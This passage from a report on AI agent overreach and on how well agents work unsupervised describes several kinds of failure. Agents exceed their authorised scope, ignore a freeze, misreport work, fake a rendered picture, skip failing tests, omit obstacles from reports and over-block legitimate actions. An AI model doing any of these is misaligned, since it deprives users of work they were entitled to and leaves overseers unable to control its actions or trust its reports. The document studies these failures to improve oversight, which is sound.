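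Replacing a checker with a stronger model from the same company did not have this effect. Codex's checker wrongly approved 82 of 84 actions, up from 77, and Qwen Code's wrongly approved 26 of 35, up from 25. Claude Code's errors fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage of checking, which Claude Code treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, Claude Code blocked 134, up from 23.

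Some errors remained even when the scope was stated. In one set of results, Codex's checker rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and medium risk, but still approved 16 of them. Its explanations were mostly that the effects would be small or reversible, which would do little to reassure a user who had forbidden the action.

Yang and colleagues derived the scope statements in this experiment from the benchmark's answer key, so the statements were complete, correct and better than most users could write. Nobody has tested what happens when a statement is partial or wrong. The benchmark was also deliberately ambiguous, which left a lot of room for improvement. Each agent did each task only once with the scope stated, and a result of zero in 128 is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

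A scope statement also works only if the agent retains it and follows it. Yue's clear instruction to wait was apparently lost during compaction, and the Replit agent acted despite the freeze. Stating the scope helps when the agent lacks information, which caused most of the overreach in this benchmark, but it protects less against an agent that loses or disregards a rule.

### Rules that users write themselves

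A rule enforced by software outside the model still holds if the transcript no longer contains it. Users could set such rules once, instead of describing the boundary in every request. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this idea with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through the scripted day described earlier, in which 7 of the 18 actions were overreach.

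One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions a model had flagged, which included all seven overreach actions and three of the required ones. A third group set four standing rules before the day began, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule said whether the agent could always act, had to ask first, or could never act.

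| | Approve every action | Model flags actions | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked, out of 7 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Participants who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who approved every action and 14.5 points less than people who saw flagged actions, but only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They received fewer approval requests than people who approved every action, but the time they saved was too small to distinguish from chance. They still reported as much control as the other groups.

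The main reason is that most of their rules didn't settle in advance whether the agent could act. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "always" for 10. When the agent asked, they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at the time, and only 15 ran automatically. None of the day's tasks required private information, so choosing "never" for that rule would have prevented the overreach without blocking any task, but only 10 of the 35 participants did so. They didn't know what the agent would later try to do, so it was reasonable not to rule out access in advance.

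It is unclear why this group approved more. The approval rates aren't quite comparable, because actions blocked by a "never" rule didn't lead to a request. But that can't fully explain the difference, since 60% of all overreach actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% and 46% in the others.

The study judged actions by the original task, so an action could count as overreach even if the user approved it. This is open to objection, because a participant who agreed to $12 travel insurance may have decided that it was a good idea. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which is hardly a failure of supervision. It is more worrying that between 35% and 74% of the people asked, depending on the group, let the agent read private messages. Participants may also have been more permissive than they would be at home, because they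 were playing a role in a session of about 11 minutes and risked no money or data of their own.

Real people approved 40% to 67% of the overreach actions put to them, which weakens the case for having agents ask first. AuthorizationBench's simulated user, by contrast, refused every forbidden action. Asking lets users decide what the agent may do, but some will allow more than they had intended.

### Fewer oversteps or fewer interruptions

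Participants took about eight seconds to approve each action. That delay is worth accepting when an action could delete a company's database, but it is burdensome for routine work. Users may also become less attentive as requests accumulate. Developers also have a reason to make agents ask less often, since Anthropic's employees preferred a version of Mythos 5 trained with a penalty for unnecessary questions.

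In the user study, having a model choose which actions to show the user for approval looked like the best compromise. It blocked nearly as much overreach as asking the user to approve every action, and required eight fewer decisions. But this works only if the model detects overreach. The study's model caught all seven overreaching actions, while the checkers in coding agents approved most of the actions they should have blocked. The study's model may have had an easier task, because it was given the day's goals and had to spot additions such as an airport lounge pass, whereas the coding checkers had to infer whose files the user meant.

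Users can reduce both oversteps and interruptions by setting more of the limits in advance. Naming the exact targets takes a few words, and the coding agents rarely overreached when they had them. A "never" rule needs only one decision, provided the user is sure no task will require the action. Withholding access is firmer still, because an agent that can only read an inbox can't delete anything from it, whatever happens to its instructions. This is impractical for tasks such as booking a flight, where the agent needs to spend money. For reversible actions, one option from the permission study is a short countdown during which the user can cancel, so that the agent interrupts only when something is wrong.

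The way an agent asks for approval also affects how much of the user's time it takes. Approving 300 deletions one by one, at eight seconds each, would have taken Yue 40 minutes. She had asked for a list of suggestions, which she could have checked all at once. An approval gate in the harness could have held every deletion until she approved the list, even after compaction had removed her instruction.

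## How well do agents do real work unsupervised, and would the user notice a failure?

An agent can stay within its authorised scope and still do a job badly. This matters more as people give agents work they used to give each other. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,106 employed US adults in which 20% said AI now handles at least one task that previously went to a colleague or contractor. Whether users can leave an agent unsupervised depends on how often its work is usable and whether they would notice when it isn't.

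### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025, gives agents projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth a combined $144,000. The projects include 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web apps. One client wanted a 3D model and photorealistic pictures of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only a recorded voice-over.

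Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good. Each project either passes or fails, so an agent gets no credit for work that a client would send back for corrections.

| Best result at the time | Automation rate | Equivalent out of 240 projects |
|---|---|---|
| First results, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
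| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which also reports about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The choice of model therefore matters a lot to someone commissioning this kind of work.

The increase up to July reflects better harnesses as well as better models. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newer agents worked on a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional programs, which they operated by taking screenshots, clicking and typing. They had up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticised each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the critic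 was satisfied or the budget ran out. The evaluators found this loop useful because agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work, but they did not measure how much of the improvement it caused.

Even at 41.3%, an agent falls short of the professional on nearly six projects out of ten, and the user can't easily predict which ones. The length of a project doesn't help the user predict this. When the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken the professional, the agents' success rates stayed level or rose slightly with length. This differs from METR's results, which come mostly from software tasks. In freelance work, the kind of project matters more. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

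### An employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own work. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a rubric of what Epoch would require of an employee, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

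Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this does not mean the models are two thirds of the way to automation, because they may have met mainly the easier requirements. The models could suggest promising research directions, for instance, but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results from an employee, so a person would still have had to find and fix the mistakes.

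GPT-6 Astra made one mistake that would have been hard to find from its report. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the conclusions would not have known that the experiment had caused the failures.

In a second round in November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.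 They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes them poor judges of whether they have finished.

The result of zero tasks is partly due to how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops each task once a model can do it will always make models look less useful than they are. Epoch is also a single employer with demanding standards. But the gap between benchmark scores and usable work is still informative, because it appeared in the models that did best on the benchmarks.

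Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar division between carrying out work and judging it. They gave agents two questions that researchers had already investigated but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, and the researchers may have been especially hard on rival answers to their own questions, but they were also the people best placed to see what was wrong.

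### Passing the test and being good enough

Automatic tests often pass work that a person would reject. In 2025, METR gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model Anthropic has since replaced, 18 programming tasks from large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests in 38% of cases, but none of it was ready for the maintainers to accept. The tests checked only whether the code worked, and even working code had too few tests of its own, poor documentation or formatting, or a design that would have been hard to maintain.

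Using another model as the judge doesn't close this gap. The Center for AI Safety used a leading model to build an automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge opened the files and inspected them as a client would. The developers adjusted it so that the pass rate it gave four earlier agents matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then applied it to two newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators | Automatic judge |
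|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

If both sets of judgements cover all 240 projects, the automatic judge passed about 43 of GPT-5.5's results and the human judges accepted 15, so at least 28 of the 43 passes, about two thirds, were wrong. The automatic judge is still useful for comparing agents, because it put the models in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.90), but a user who relied on it to decide which work to accept would mostly have accepted bad work.

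One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator instead of rendering its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect its geometry. Operating such programs is among current agents' weakest skills, so an agent that can't do the job well may not be able to check it either. A human client in a hurry could also miss the flaws by looking only at the picture.

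### Large projects that worked

By contrast, some engineers have used agents to finish projects that would once have taken years. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude translated about 535,000 lines of it from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from Engineer's Codex, reports that one engineer did most of this using agents, with support from a team. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the work would previously have taken a whole team a year or two.

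In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, had earlier taken 20 person-years.

These projects were far larger than most of the freelance commissions, so size alone can't explain why agents failed at the smaller jobs. The successful projects had results that people or software could check. When engineers translate a program into another language, the old version defines what the new one should do, and they can run the same tests on both. A proof is even easier to check, because a small, trusted program verifies every step, regardless of how confident the model was or how many wrong turns it took. There is no comparable check for whether an advertisement builds trust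 in a tree-care company, or whether a research finding matters.

A successful check covers only what it tests. For example, some of the proofs show that test programs built from a library for a type of computer chip can't crash with a memory error. These proofs apply only to programs that do one thing at a time and to inputs up to a set size. Somebody also has to choose a property worth proving, because a correct proof of an unimportant one is of little use.

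The success stories are a worse guide than the benchmark results to how often agents succeed, because people publish an account of an 11-day rewrite if it works, and nobody has counted the rewrites that engineers abandoned. The Bun project was also supervised by an engineer, who was there throughout to notice when the work was going wrong. It is good evidence that one person can direct an enormous amount of agents' work when tests are available, but weaker evidence that the agents could have done that work unsupervised.

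### What users complain about

Mittal and colleagues looked for failures in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written in eight communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They counted a post only if the agent had carried out a task in a way the user hadn't expected, and excluded cases where the agent simply couldn't solve the problem. They built a list of failure types by hand from 120 posts, used a language model to search for types they had missed, and ended up with 23 types in seven groups. A language model then found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts.

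| Group | Kinds | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 3 | 29.0% | Running on without making progress |
| Following instructions and plans | 4 | 26.8% | Departing from a plan that the user approved |
| False accounts | 4 | 17.3% | Reporting a change to a file that the agent never made |
| Limits of authority | 6 | 15.7% | Taking a serious step without asking |
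| Social conduct | 4 | 6.8% | Stating a wrong answer with confidence |
| Exposing information | 1 | 2.5% | Revealing customers' names and bookings |
| Passing the check without doing the job | 1 | 1.9% | Skipping failing tests instead of repairing the code |

Some of these failures are obvious to anyone watching. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. Users find other failures only by accident or when they check the work. Another user discovered that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, though it had reported doing so.

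### Why the posts do not give a failure rate

Only 2.7% of the posts described a failure, but this doesn't mean that agents fail at 2.7% of tasks. Nobody knows how many tasks the people on these forums had delegated, and many posts were not about a particular task. People are also more likely to post about something annoying or strange than about routine work. Programming communities were among the largest and most active, so other kinds of work may be underrepresented. The language model that sorted the posts was set to avoid false alarms, and in a test against human readers it missed about a third of the failures.

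The shares in the table also don't show how common each failure is relative to the others, because users can only post about failures they have noticed. Suppose agents get stuck in a loop on 2% of tasks and give a false account of their work on 6%. If users notice 90% of the loops but only 15% of the false accounts, they will notice loops on 1.8% of tasks and false accounts on 0.9%. Loops would appear twice as common as false accounts, when they were actually a third as common.

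The second part of the study suggests that the number of posts about a kind of failure is a poor guide to how many users have experienced it. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 frequent agent users, nearly half of them software engineers. Each person read descriptions and short scenarios for five of the 23 kinds of failure and reported whether they had experienced them. The number of people who had experienced a kind of failure was almost unrelated to the number of posts about it, with a rank correlation of 0.03.

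Memory was no better a guide to whether an agent had failed. Before seeing any scenarios, the participants tried to recall an occasion when an agent had failed them. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the sort the researchers meant, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 kinds. After the participants read the scenarios, each of the 23 kinds was recognised from experience by at least one of them. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A user who remembers no problems from the past month therefore has rather weak evidence that there were none.

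### Serious failures and noticeable ones

Participants also rated how serious each kind of failure was and how easy it would be to notice, both on a scale from 1 to 5. They tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between the two ratings across the 23 kinds. Bypassing a security control had the highest average rating for seriousness, 4.24, followed by exposing information at 4.14, while asking for approval too often was near the low end at 1.93. Failures rated as both serious and hard to notice included giving a false account of completed work, taking serious steps without asking, and passing work to other agents without permission.

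These ratings are opinions about how easy failures are to notice, not measurements. Between 14 and 17 people rated each kind of failure, and some may have rated a failure as more serious because they thought it would stay hidden. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice and less serious than those who had not. They may have been reassured by the experience or learned where to look. But participants could report only failures they had noticed, so ratings from people with experience of a failure probably make it look easier to catch than it is. Someone whose agent had bypassed a security control without their knowledge, for example, would have answered that this had never happened to them.

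A direct test would hide known failures in agents' work and count how many the users found. The survey is no substitute for that test, but other evidence supports its result. The faked bathroom picture and the misread pilot experiment both looked like finished work. So did many of the documents in the editing experiment described earlier, where the leading models tended to introduce errors rather than delete text.

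Researchers have paid little attention to some of these problems. Eleven of the 17 people asked had seen an agent keep running without making progress, yet Mittal and colleagues found only three papers proposing remedies for this, and no surveys or benchmarks. Of the 214 research efforts they found across all 23 kinds of problem, only 20 studied an agent working for a user. Their search probably missed some work, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most tests still don't cover the problems users face.

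### Obstacles missing from the report

A user who doesn't inspect the work depends on the agent to mention what went wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office tasks.

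An agent can make such an omission without writing anything false. If a user asks for a summary of five sales reports and one is missing, the agent can summarise the other four accurately and not mention the gap. The user may then mistake the total of those four for the whole year's sales. A permission system wouldn't block this, because the agent has stayed within its authorised scope.

OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. This is encouraging because instructions are easy to add and need no retraining. Users can write similar ones, such as asking for a list of everything the agent could not open, finish or confirm. Changing the instructions was also the most common remedy in the survey, making up 36% of the longer-term measures that experienced participants described. But some omissions remain, and when a report mentions no obstacles,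 the user can't tell whether the agent met none or left them out.

The harness is a better source because it can record the error a tool returns when an agent tries to open a missing file, whether or not the model mentions it. A program could then attach a list of failed actions to every report. One participant in the survey had stopped trusting an agent's summaries and always read the list of changed lines before accepting its code. Mittal and colleagues recommend that agents' interfaces provide evidence of this kind, such as screenshots or short replays, and organise it by the goals the user set. A log of every action is hard to read, and few people will search one for a problem they don't suspect.

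### When to leave an agent alone

The evidence supports leaving an agent to work by itself if checking its results is cheap. Suppose a job would take a person T minutes, the agent produces a usable result with probability p, and a check takes c minutes. If the check catches every failure and the person then does the job from scratch, the average time spent is

c + (1 − p) × T

This is less than T only if c is less than p × T. At Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3%, delegating a one-hour job saves time if the check takes less than about 25 minutes. Looking over a chart takes a minute or two. Checking a pilot experiment properly may mean running it again, which saves the user no time. With an automatic check, the agent can keep trying by itself until it succeeds, provided that work that passes is actually good.

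Whether a user can skip the check altogether also depends on how long an unnoticed failure would take to fix. If it would take H minutes, a check is worth making whenever the checking time c is less than (1 − p) × H, where p is the agent's success rate. An agent that files photographs correctly 90% of the time can reasonably go unchecked if a misplaced photograph takes ten minutes to fix, because fixing mistakes would take an average of one minute per photograph, less than a five-minute check. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time still needs the same five-minute check if a failure would take more than 500 minutes to fix, or a little over eight hours. A wrong payment or a false research finding could easily take that long.

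Users rarely know how often an agent will fail at their own work. Published figures are a poor substitute, since two models with similar benchmark results were 17 points apart on Epoch's tasks. Users can estimate the failure rate by carefully checking the agent's first results, but they may need to check more of them than they expect. An agent that fails one time in ten has about a 4% chance of producing 30 good results in a row, so 30 straight successes rule out only failure rates of about 10% or more.

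Actions should also be reversible. Wang and colleagues studied 695 reported incidents and found that what people can see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends on the agent's setup as well as the model. The same agent on the same task can leave a user with a draft to discard or a deleted database, depending on how much it does before a person is next involved. An approval step does not rule out failure, because all 12 kinds of failure in their classification occurred both when people took part at every step and when the agent took the lead. In some cases, people had stopped supervising while the system still seemed to be working well.

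Letting an agent work on a copy is therefore safer than relying on someone to step in. Programmers routinely keep an agent's changes separate until they have run the tests, then accept or discard them all at once. But a user can only undo a mistake after noticing it. If an agent damages a set of accounts and nobody looks at them for a year, the last good copy may be gone.

Errors also have to be tolerable for everyone they affect, not just the user. The high-autonomy incidents that Wang and colleagues collected included harm to people who had never used the agent, and such people can't check its work or refuse it. For example, an agent's mistakes in draft replies to customers waste its user's time, but customers bear some of the harm if the agent sends the replies itself.

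Many jobs meet these conditions only in part, so users can give an agent the parts that do and handle the rest themselves. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents managed the engineering but did not produce a result that the original researchers would accept. A researcher could leave an agent to write and test the code overnight, but decide personally which experiment to run and what its results mean.
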